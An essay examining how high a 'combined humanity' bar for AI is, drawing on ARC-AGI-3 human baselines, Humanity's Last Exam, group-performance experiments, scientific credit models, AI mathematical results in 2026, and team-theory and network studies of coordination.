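The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation selected the games much as before. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten people tried each game, and that the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Humans can therefore again solve 100%, but that figure doesn't show how often individual players fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

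The benchmark scores players on finishing and on how many actions they need on each level compared with a human baseline. It squares the ratio, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level.

At first, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median because the old baseline rewarded luck. On at least one level, players had to choose early between options without knowing which was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. One or two lucky runs could then set a standard that nobody could match by reasoning. Here again, luck raises the pooled score, because the best of many results is better than even a very good player can expect to achieve.

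The change moved the baseline from near the top of the pool to the median of the players who completed the level. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median of everyone who tried would be someone who gave up or got stuck. In the game that only two of 14 players finished, the foundation's rule takes the slower of the two as the median for the last level. That player is also the second-best, so the old and new baselines are the same for that level.

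The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

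Astra's average margin is a clear win over the typical successful player, but not necessarily over the pool. Suppose five people complete a level in 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 actions, and an AI takes 48. The AI beats the median of 100 by about Astra's average margin, and would have beaten the old baseline of 70, but it loses to the person who took 40. The foundation's "best first-run playthrough" makes this stricter comparison by using the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if a different person did best each time. It almost exactly measures pooled separate efforts. The official score doesn't use this measure, and an AI scoring 99.9% could either beat it or fall short of it.

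### When the pool includes the people who wrote the questions

Epoch removed one of the original 24 problems from its competition because a participant turned out to have written it. That was fair, but it raises a problem for any benchmark based on all of humanity, since humanity includes the people who write the questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, is an extreme case of this pooling. It has about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of an ancient inscription in Palmyrene script. Each question's writer knows the answer, but the person who wrote the hummingbird question probably can't read Palmyrene, and nobody could answer most of the exam.

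If 1,000 authors each wrote two or three of a benchmark's questions and could answer only their own, each would score about 0.1%. Pooled, they would score 100%, provided the official answers were right. Real specialists would do better than 0.1%, because a chemist can answer other chemists' questions, but even a very learned person would score far below the pool.

The exam's makers also selected the questions, but in the opposite direction from ARC. They tested submissions on leading AI models and rejected questions that the models could answer. Selection therefore partly explains the low initial AI scores, just as it partly explains ARC's human score of 100%. In the exam's original paper, by Phan and colleagues, the best AI score was 8%. Later models have scored far higher, almost certainly above what any living person could score alone, but still below the authors' 100%.

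The authors' 100% probably doesn't measure performance, because each author chose to ask about something she already knew, perhaps after years of research. If authors' answers count, the human pool gets full marks on every exam ever written, including those nobody passed, and an AI can at best tie. It would be more useful to exclude each question's author, as Epoch did, and count the questions that another specialist could answer, though one might be hard to find for the more obscure questions.

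## How high is the bar for humanity as it is actually organised?

In the competitions above, the contestants' results were pooled on paper after the contests ended. In practice, people work together during a task. They divide up the work, correct each other's mistakes and sometimes talk each other out of good ideas. If "all of humanity combined" means humanity as it is actually organised, the benchmark includes all of these effects. For small groups, we can measure the effect of working together by comparing people who cooperate with the same number of people who work separately.

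### Four people taking turns

Steiner, whose types of task appeared earlier, defined a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its process loss. The potential is what the members' abilities would allow on that kind of task. The three friends shelling peas have a potential of 18 kilos an hour. If they shell only 15 because two of them keep reaching for the same bowl and the third has stopped to look at his phone, their process loss is 3 kilos an hour. In the quiz, their potential is 10, so they lose 4 if they go with the confident answer of the friend whose level is 6.

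Much of the evidence on process loss comes from studies of brainstorming. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised it, claimed in the 1950s that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 with twelve groups of four men and 48 men working alone, who brainstormed on the same three problems in 12-minute sessions. The researchers then sorted the 48 at random into twelve imaginary groups of four and merged the lists within each group, counting a repeated idea only once. The merged lists contained nearly twice as many ideas as the real groups had produced.

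Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 experiments comparing people who brainstormed together with people who worked apart. People working apart produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe tested whether real groups produce fewer ideas than merged lists from people working alone because people slack off when they know their ideas will be pooled. They gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. They told some boys that each person's ideas would be assessed, and others that only the combined list would be. Individual assessment raised the average for real groups from 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the average for merged lists from 65 to 84, so the gap was as wide as before. The merged lists also contained more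 good ideas, about 13 against 3 when the boys expected individual assessment.

Fear of being judged didn't explain much either. Students working alone had fewer ideas when they thought judges or classmates would evaluate them. In a later experiment, though, people working apart far outproduced groups whether or not the researchers had made them nervous.

The remaining possible cause was the rule that only one person speaks at a time. Diehl and Stroebe asked students to suggest ways of reducing unemployment. They put some in separate rooms with a panel of lights showing who was talking, and told them to speak only when all the lights were off. Others had the same lights but could ignore them.

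| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
| --- | --- |
| Together around a table | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| In separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Alone | 106 |

Having to wait was enough to halve the output, even for people who couldn't hear the others. Talk filled only 73% of the session, so the groups hadn't run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in memory at once, so they stop developing new ones while they wait to speak. Each row of the table comes from just three groups of four, so the figures are rough, but the difference between taking turns and not is too large to put down to chance.

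The loss from taking turns should grow with group size, and an earlier experiment with groups of five, seven and nine found a widening gap. If all of humanity had to share one meeting, it would produce hardly any ideas. But most human work doesn't require taking turns. Two chemists in different cities can write down their thoughts at the same time and read each other's papers when it suits them. People also have to choose among their ideas, and Rietzschel and colleagues found that those who had brainstormed apart were no better at picking out their best ones.

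### When talking helps

Cooperation looks much better in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006), which gave a puzzle to individuals and to groups of two to five. Ten letters stand for ten numbers in an unknown order. On each trial, the players propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one or more letters stand for and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

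A clever sum reveals more than a simple one. If A is 5 and B is 7, the answer to A + B is two letters, the ones that stand for 1 and 2. Two different digits can't add up to more than 17, so a player who gets a two-letter answer can work out that its first letter stands for 1.

Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. This is a strong result because pooling separate attempts would yield only the best of them. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on a similar puzzle.

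Groups probably do well here because anyone can check a good inference once somebody explains it. Older evidence for this comes from Shaw's 1932 puzzle experiment, whose results Lorge and Solomon later explained by pooling alone. According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, the suggestions that Shaw's groups rejected were mostly wrong, and were usually rejected by someone other than the person who made them. People working apart have to catch their own mistakes. The same survey mentions a 1938 study in which groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

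In Laughlin's experiment, groups of three did better than pairs, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The best of N separate attempts keeps improving slowly as N grows. The experiment stopped at five people, but if the pattern continued, the best attempt from a large enough pool of people working separately would beat a single cooperating group.

Brainstorming and code-breaking may differ in too many ways for us to tell what makes the difference. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, therefore kept the task the same and changed only how complicated it was. People had to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and some rules applied, such as that two particular students couldn't share a room or live next door to each other. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while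 a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. They then gave five new versions to 196 groups of three, whose members could chat by text and move students around at the same time, and to 234 people working alone.

The researchers compared each group with individuals drawn three at a time. On average, the groups' solutions were better than those of a randomly chosen person, but slightly worse than those of the person among the three who had scored highest in the earlier test. On the hardest version, though, the groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and scored more per minute than even the most efficient ones, while on the easy versions they were less efficient than a well-chosen person working alone.

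The timing data help to explain this. Groups wasted time by trying more things after they had found their best solution and by taking longer to agree that they were finished. These delays were about as long on easy problems as on hard ones. But groups reached their best solution sooner on hard problems, and on the hardest ones this more than made up for the delays. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

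This comparison favours groups more than a comparison with pooled results would. Almaatouq and colleagues chose the individual by past performance, as a manager would. Pooling would keep the best of all three results, which is always at least as good as the chosen individual's, so the groups would have lost by more on solution quality.

A larger experiment in *The Task Space* covered 20 tasks, with 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of an equal number of individuals on only five. Depending on the task and the group size, their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups did well at unscrambling words and poorly at moral dilemmas. Complexity had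 helped groups assign rooms, but it made them do worse at Whac-a-Mole.

Real cooperation can therefore fall well below pooled separate efforts or rise above them. Sometimes the result also depends on how performance is scored. In a task about sorting foods into categories, the groups came up with 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. They may still have done worse than pooled separate efforts, because three people working apart could have up to three times as many ideas as one person if their lists didn't overlap.

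### The record as the bar

Nobody can run these experiments on a civilisation, since there is no second humanity whose members we could keep apart. We can observe what people have achieved so far, so the bar for humanity as organised is the existing record, such as the best published proof, the most efficient engine built, the current market price of a share, or the best weather forecast for tomorrow.

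Humanity's record is convenient because we can usually look it up. It also favours humans in one respect, because it includes the work of people who died long ago. An engine designer today starts from two centuries of other people's engines. But the record only reflects the effort people have made. If nobody has tried to build a better mousetrap for submarines, the best existing one may be terrible, and any competent engineer could beat it in an afternoon.

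How high the bar is depends a lot on how people choose what to work on. Scientists work partly for credit, and *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) shows how sensible researchers who want credit can end up working on the wrong problems.

Suppose two researchers each have a year to spend on one of two problems. Solving problem A is worth 10 to the world and solving problem B is worth 4. Either researcher would solve either problem in that time, and if both solve the same one, they split the credit equally. If both work on A, each gets credit worth 5. Neither wants to switch to B, because B would bring only 4. The world gets 10, but it would have got 14 if they had worked on different problems.

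Kleinberg and Oren proved that the waste has a limit in the basic version of their model. With n researchers, the best possible arrangement is worth at most 2 − 1/n times what the researchers achieve by chasing credit. That is 1.5 times for two researchers and almost double for a large field. But the model assumes that everyone knows how valuable and how difficult each problem is, whereas real researchers have to guess, and a whole field can make the same mistake.

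One cure is to give too much credit for B. If the field treats B as worth 6, one of the researchers will switch to it, and the world will get its 14. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), a paper about the order of authors' names, also describes the result as meaning that a field may have to over-reward its key challenges to make sure that somebody solves them. The other cure is to divide the credit unfairly. If the more famous researcher takes 9 of the 10 points for A, the less famous one will do better by working on B. The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency of credit to go to the already famous the Matthew effect. It makes science more productive in this example, although people usually complain about it. Obvious unfairness in science therefore doesn't show that the record is much lower than it could be.

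Funding also affects which research gets done. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that funding agencies mostly support people with PhDs, and that a PhD usually requires a meaningful result within a few years. A student who attempts a very ambitious project and finds nothing may never get another chance. The commenters added that researchers can protect themselves by mixing risky projects with safe ones, and that agencies knowingly fund some risky work. Drug companies also pay for research that mostly fails.

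Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about how much all this matters. One had counted significant advances on four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so adding more scientists produces more papers but not more progress. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of these commenters, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave it as an example. The first experiments, which were worth a Nobel prize, involved putting a flake on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Within several years, a publishable experiment could require a clean stack of graphene and boron nitride with wires in exact positions.

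Humanity's record is far below what the same people could achieve with better organisation if the first commenter is right, but may be quite close to it if the others are. The counts don't show who is right because both explanations predict them, as one of the commenters who favoured the second explanation recognised. I would also expect any list of the most significant advances to include a similar number from each century, however much science each produced, because lists are short.

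### Why corporations are not superintelligent

Companies are perhaps the most deliberately organised groups we have, and some writers have said they are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky disagrees, and a comment under AI Impacts' article sets out his argument, which rests on instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never find a better way to reach its goals than the one it chose. A strong chess program is like this for nearly everyone, so when one of its moves looks like a blunder, you conclude that you have missed something.

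People don't usually think this way about companies. An employee who says her firm could make more money by dropping a product may well be right. The comment notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake. Many investors had known about the mistake for years but had no way to profit from correcting it, so it continued.

Someone who knows that a share will rise by 10% next week can buy it today, which pushes up the price and tends to correct the underpricing. Humanity's record on pricing heavily traded shares is therefore very hard to beat, though its record on how to run the companies behind them may be fairly easy to improve on.

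Yudkowsky extended this to other institutions in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which in his view kept money too tight for years, at great cost to the economy. Many economists had publicly criticised the policy, but the people who set it had little to gain personally from changing it, and no outsider could make money by correcting it.

A reply under the AI Impacts article objects that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient compared with a market, which draws on many more people, and still be efficient compared with something weaker. Spotting a mistake is also very different from doing better overall. The employee who is right about the product couldn't run the firm by herself, and an aircraft manufacturer with a hundred obvious faults can still build airliners when none of its critics can.

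Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows both that companies are not superintelligent and that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to beat them. An AI that ran the aircraft manufacturer with fifty obvious faults instead of a hundred would do better than the company does now, even though employees could still point out fifty improvements.

### What AI's new proofs show

Mathematics is a good test of this reading because its record is public and proofs can be checked. In 2026, AI beat that record on some very famous problems.

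The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. It had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

In the same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is about linear programming, which is finding the best plan within a set of simple limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with limited flour and oven time. Fast methods have existed since 1979, but the number of steps they need can grow with the number of digits in the figures. The AI found a fast method without this drawback.

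The other is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path along edges exists between any two corners of every convex shape with flat faces, even in a very large number of dimensions. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026) reports that this is false. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

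Humanity had no solution in any of these cases, so any correct solution beats its record. How impressive that is depends on how hard people had tried. Suppose strong mathematicians have spent a total of 3,000 working years on a problem without success. If each year had offered even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a solution, there would be a 95% chance that somebody would have solved it by now. The problem is therefore probably very hard for people, at least with the methods they have been using. Now suppose they have spent only three years on it. Even if a specialist had a 50% chance of solving it each year, there would be a one in eight chance that it was still unsolved, so it may be open only because almost nobody has worked on it.

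This calculation treats the years as independent, which they aren't. Mathematicians read about each other's failures and may all avoid the one approach that would have worked. A famous problem may also get less direct work than its fame suggests, since a student who spends a whole PhD on it will probably have no thesis at the end.

Even so, many strong people had clearly attempted all three of these problems. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. The mathematician Steve Smale had put the linear programming question on a list of problems for the twenty-first century. Mathematicians had even tried to solve the Hirsch conjecture together in an open online collaboration that Kalai hosted in 2010. An AI that solves problems like these has done something that the mathematical community, as it was actually organised, could not do in decades of trying. The AI could draw on everything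 people had already published, but so could every mathematician alive in 2026.

These results don't show that AI beats the record everywhere in mathematics. According to a Yam News report from November 2026, several of the other million-dollar problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, had still not been solved by either AI or humans.

Neglected problems give much weaker evidence. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some of which few people have ever looked at. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that were unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. In a sense, it had only matched humanity, since people had already solved the problems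 and the solutions had been overlooked. But if humanity's record includes only what its experts can find, GPT-5 improved on that record by finding the papers.

An AI that solves a neglected problem beats humanity as organised, because humanity as organised leaves some problems unattended. The AI may not have beaten the best expert, who could perhaps have solved the problem in a month if anyone had asked her. This is one way the bar for humanity as organised can be lower than the bar for a single person.

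Some records fall in between. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is, and mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches, using a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in a few months. People had tried hard to break this record, but the method had been available for twenty years, so some of the gain may have come from searching more with a good human idea.

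The solutions may also help with the dispute over whether poor organisation or difficulty holds science back. If an AI proves an old conjecture in a few pages, using standard methods from two fields whose members rarely talk to each other, better-organised mathematicians could probably have proved it long ago. If the proof depends on hundreds of pages of new theory, the obstacle was the difficulty of the problem.

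### A threshold tied to the present day

Bostrom's 2014 book describes collective superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises as a system of many smaller intellects that can improve by adding more of them or by organising them better. To qualify, a group must vastly outperform every current collective intelligence, and every other current thinking system, across many very general domains. By "current", Bostrom meant the early twenty-first century. He noted that people today might already come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when humans lived in small bands.

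Oddly, Bostrom's definition for a single mind compares it with the best human minds, while a group has to beat the best existing groups. A machine that designed airliners as well as Boeing does would be far ahead of any individual engineer, but a new company that did the same would only match an existing one.

A bar tied to humanity's present performance can also move when the AI's ability stays the same. Suppose the world's scientists solve 100 important problems a year and an AI solves 150. If governments close half the universities and the scientists' total falls to 50, the AI goes from solving 1.5 times as many problems as they do to solving three times as many, although it is no better at science. If the scientists instead reorganise and solve 200, the AI no longer beats humanity. The AI can itself raise the bar, if the scientists reach 200 by using it.

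Fixing the date, as Bostrom did, stops the bar from moving but creates two problems. An AI built in 2100 might easily outperform the humanity of 2014 and still be well behind the people of its own time, whom it would have to deal with in any conflict. We also can't give the humanity of 2014 new tests. We know which theorems it had proved and which engines it had built, but we can't ask it to design a vaccine for a virus that appeared in 2026.

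## How high is the bar if humanity coordinates ideally?

If humanity coordinates ideally, the bar is the best result that any organisation of the same people could reach. Unlike a bar based on present institutions, it doesn't move when the institutions change. For example, closing half the universities wouldn't lower it, because an ideal organiser would reopen them.

"Best" here means best on average, because a badly organised village may still find the lost ring in the first minute by luck.

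### Why no other bar can be higher

Imagine a list of every way in which the same people could organise themselves for a task, with the average result of each. The bar is the highest number on the list. The list includes today's institutions, everyone working apart, and the best expert working alone. If V(o) is the average result of organisation o, then

max V(o) ≥ V(today's institutions), V(everyone apart), V(best expert alone).

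This bar is the highest number on the list, so it is never below the others. It can equal them, as it does for the eye chart.

The proof requires every arrangement on the list to have the same people, time and tools. If today's engine designers can build on earlier engines, ideally organised designers must be able to as well. If a pooled score uses an answer key to pick out the right answers, the ideal organisation must have the same key.

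Choosing the arrangement also has to take no time. Suppose the 100 villagers spend part of their hour agreeing on who searches where. If the meeting takes 20 minutes, each of them has time for two-thirds of a plot, and the chance of finding the ring falls from 100% to 67%. If it takes 25 minutes, the chance is 58%, below the 63% they would get by scattering at random. A clever organiser would skip the meeting in that case, but working out that it isn't worthwhile also takes time.

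The planner's help must be limited, though. A planner who knew where the ring was would need only one villager. A planner who could think indefinitely without that time being counted could prove a theorem alone and dictate the proof to a typist, and then the bar would not measure what the people can do. So the planner may know who is good at what and how likely various outcomes are, but must leave the task itself to the people.

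Humanity also couldn't reach all of these bars at once. The best organisation for cancer research and the best one for battery research would both need some of the same chemists. So an AI that falls short of the bar on every task might still get more done overall than humanity could.

### Telephones, shared goals and good plans

Ideal coordination combines perfect communication (messages arrive intact and take no resources to send), a shared goal, and the best plan for reaching it. A group can have any of these without the others, so good communication doesn't guarantee a shared goal or the best plan.

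Economists have a theory of groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, called such a group a team and considered it a particularly simple form of organisation. Roy Radner, who later wrote a book on teams with Marschak, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may know different things.

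*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) works through an example in which each manager knows only how much of her own resource has arrived. She can send it to a joint production line, which needs equal amounts of every resource, or put it to a less valuable use of her own. Anything she sends that the others can't match is wasted.

As an invented example, suppose one manager receives bicycle frames and another receives pairs of wheels. Each delivery is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the manager who receives it knows its size. A frame and a pair of wheels make a bicycle worth £100. Either manager can instead sell her frames or pairs of wheels as spares for £25 each.

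Arrow proved that if the managers can't exchange messages, the best rule is for each to send everything up to the same fixed ceiling and keep the rest for the other use. Here the ceiling is 50. Raising it by one would produce an extra bicycle only when both deliveries are larger than 50, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is £25. But each manager would give up a £25 spare whenever her own delivery is larger than 50, which happens half the time, so the average loss for the two combined is also £25.

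| What the managers do | Average takings per day |
| --- | --- |
| Sell everything as spares | £2,500 |
| Send everything to the workshop | £3,333 |
| Follow the best rule that needs no messages | £3,542 |
| Tell each other what has arrived, then match the amounts | £4,167 |

Perfect communication therefore adds £625 a day to what a well-planned but silent team can earn, but it adds nothing if the managers have the wrong incentives. Suppose each manager's bonus depends on the sales of her own spares plus a fifth of bicycle sales. Each bicycle then counts for £20 towards her bonus, while her part would have counted for £25 if sold as a spare. Both managers will sell everything as spares, and takings will fall to £2,500 however often they talk. Bargaining wouldn't change this, because a bicycle counts for £40 towards their combined bonuses, while the separate parts count for £50.

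A shared goal and a telephone don't guarantee a good plan either. If both managers have always sent everything to the workshop and neither thinks of comparing numbers first, they will take £3,333. Experienced people miss good plans quite often. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, a study in *Management Science*, asked sixty business and government executives to design an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Few of them did any calculations, and only 10% recommended the solution that was best according to team theory.

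For humanity as a whole, the shared goal may well be the most demanding of these assumptions. Two drug companies working on the same molecule can communicate, and could probably agree on a sensible way to divide the experiments, but each wants the patent. Assuming a shared goal leaves people's abilities unchanged, which is arguably enough for a comparison of abilities. But it also makes them fairly unlike real people, since all eight billion would be willing to stop what they were doing to help with someone else's theorem.

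### Why the best plan is hard to find

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to plan for a team, often with robots in mind. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) gives the example of two robots pushing a box. Exchanging messages takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each often has to act only on its own sensor readings. A plan has to specify what each robot will do after every series of readings it might get.

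The paper analyses how hard it is to decide whether any joint plan scores at least K on average, which is the same as deciding whether the bar for the ideally coordinated team is at least K. For two or more robots, it proves that no method can always do this in polynomial time, meaning that in the worst cases the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The number of steps probably grows doubly exponentially. A problem of size 8 might take 2^8, or 256, steps with ordinary exponential growth, but 2^256 steps, a 78-digit number, with doubly exponential growth.

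The proof is based on a puzzle about covering a floor with patterned tiles, only some of which may lie next to each other. Two people in separate rooms are each given the position of one random square and name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other was given. They lose a point if their answers clash, for instance if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire floor, which may have billions of squares.

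If the two people could talk, the puzzle would be easy. Each would say which square she had, and they would only need to find two tiles that suited those squares. They could often do this even if nobody could tile the whole floor.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved something similar for teams in general. Their teams consist of selfless members who all want exactly the same thing. If messages are free, the members can do no better than to tell each other everything they observe. The reason is the copying argument from the ordering proof, with messages in place of institutions. Under full sharing, each member can work out what she would have known under any other arrangement and act exactly as she would have acted then. The team therefore does at least as well, and might use the extra information to do better.

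A team that shares everything faces the same planning problem as one person who sees everything the members see and controls everything they do. This problem is easier than the general one, but it probably still has no polynomial-time method. It does have one if the members' combined observations always reveal the exact situation, as when a dozen people with cameras can together see every street in a town.

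Planning is still hard when a team is limited to a single decision. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that this version is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

These results are about the worst cases. The best plans for picking apples and for finding the ring are fairly obvious, but nobody knows the best way to organise a million scientists to understand ageing, and perhaps nobody could work it out in the time available. The ordering proof uses the best plan that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. A lower and perhaps more natural bar would use the best plan people could find with reasonable effort, but then somebody has to decide how much effort is reasonable.

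### When sharing results makes a group worse

Sharing everything may not be the best policy for a group, even when messages are free. In a well-known model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists do better when they share less.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. An established treatment has a well-known success rate, and a new one might be better or worse. Each researcher works on whichever treatment she thinks is better, and only work on the new treatment produces evidence about it. At the start, C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it.

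Suppose the new treatment really is better, but C and D both get slightly disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Anyone who learns of one result should therefore multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds, and anyone who learns of both should multiply them by four-ninths.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, at the start | After seeing only her own results | After seeing everybody's results |
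| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the four share their results, each ends up less than 50% confident that the new treatment is better. They all go back to the old one, so no new evidence arrives and they never learn their mistake. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this is not rare. If D had seen only her own results, she would have run another round of tests and might have discovered the mistake.

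Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The groups that shared less settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, the proportion of pairs in contact predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and groups with less contact did better. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a highly connected group as in a sparsely connected one.

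Zollman's result is consistent with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem because Zollman's researchers have a poor plan. Each does what looks best to her today, and nobody considers what the group would learn if one of them kept testing the new treatment. An ideal organiser would let all four share their results but still ask D to keep testing it. Without a good plan, a group can therefore do worse with perfect communication than with patchy communication. If "ideally coordinated" meant only that everyone could talk freely, the ordering proof would fail.

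The effect may also be rare. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one only slightly more often, at 50.1%. With the new treatment at 51%, and groups of ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, sharing less improved a group's chance of success by under two percentage points. At 52.5% and above, it made no difference.

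Larger groups also benefited less, because they collected so much evidence that a few unlucky results hardly mattered. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, groups that shared everything settled on the better treatment 99.12% of the time, and groups that shared only with neighbours always did. But sharing everything took 20 rounds on average, while sharing only with neighbours took 1,977. If each round is a year-long clinical trial, the extra 0.88 percentage points would take nearly two thousand more years, a delay few patients would accept.

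In these simulations, Rosenstock and colleagues found that sharing less made groups slower but never less reliable. They suggest that a group can avoid the problem without hiding data if some members are stubborn or curious enough to keep testing both options, or if everyone demands more evidence before giving up on one.

Researchers still disagree about which networks best help groups solve complex problems. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) notes that earlier studies reached contradictory conclusions, some favouring networks that slow information down and others favouring efficient ones. Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between a network's structure and its members' beliefs as quite complex. The disagreement matters less for ideally coordinated humanity than for real laboratories, since an ideal organiser can use whichever network suits the task, but it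 matters a lot for anyone who assumes that connecting everybody to everybody else is ideal.

### Eight billion one-page reports

Another, simpler problem with connecting everybody to everybody is that reading takes time. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people writes a one-page report on what they know about some problem, and one person reads them all at two minutes a page. That would take 16 billion minutes, or about 30,000 years without sleep. Communication would be perfect in the sense used above, since the messages were free and arrived intact, but hardly any of the reports would be read in time to be useful.

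The usual solution is a hierarchy. Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, start from the fact that a firm's owners have limited time and must delegate to subordinates, who must delegate further for the same reason. If each manager reads reports from ten people, eight billion people need about ten layers of managers. A manager can read ten one-page reports in 20 minutes. If she then spends 40 minutes writing a one-page summary for her boss, news from the bottom reaches the top in about ten hours.

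This cuts the time from 30,000 years to ten hours, but each layer reduces ten pages to one. If the last manager summarises everything on one page of 3,000 characters and gives everyone equal space, each person's report gets less than a millionth of a letter.

How much this matters depends on the task. If the managers are counting apples, each adds up ten numbers and passes on the total, which loses nothing anyone needs. If they are looking for a proof that software can check, each passes on any proof that works. Summarising causes problems when two people each hold half of an idea. Suppose a nurse in Peru has noticed an odd side effect and a chemist in Finland could explain it. If the hierarchy places people at random, there is a 90% chance that the only manager above both of them is the one at the top. Both facts would then have to get through nine rounds of summarising to reach that manager.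 If each manager keeps one fact in ten at random, each fact has a one in a billion chance of getting there.

A good organiser would do better, for example by grouping people by subject instead of at random, or by giving them a searchable library. A library lets the chemist find the nurse's report without anyone reading the other eight billion, if he thinks to look for it. But no arrangement removes the limit altogether. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity, and evaluates an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives.

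Adding up 1,000 numbers shows the trade-off. One clerk needs 999 additions. Ten clerks can add 100 numbers each, and then one of them can add the ten subtotals, so the whole job takes the time of 108 additions. However many clerks there are, the job takes at least ten rounds of addition, because adding numbers in pairs can at best halve how many are left each round.

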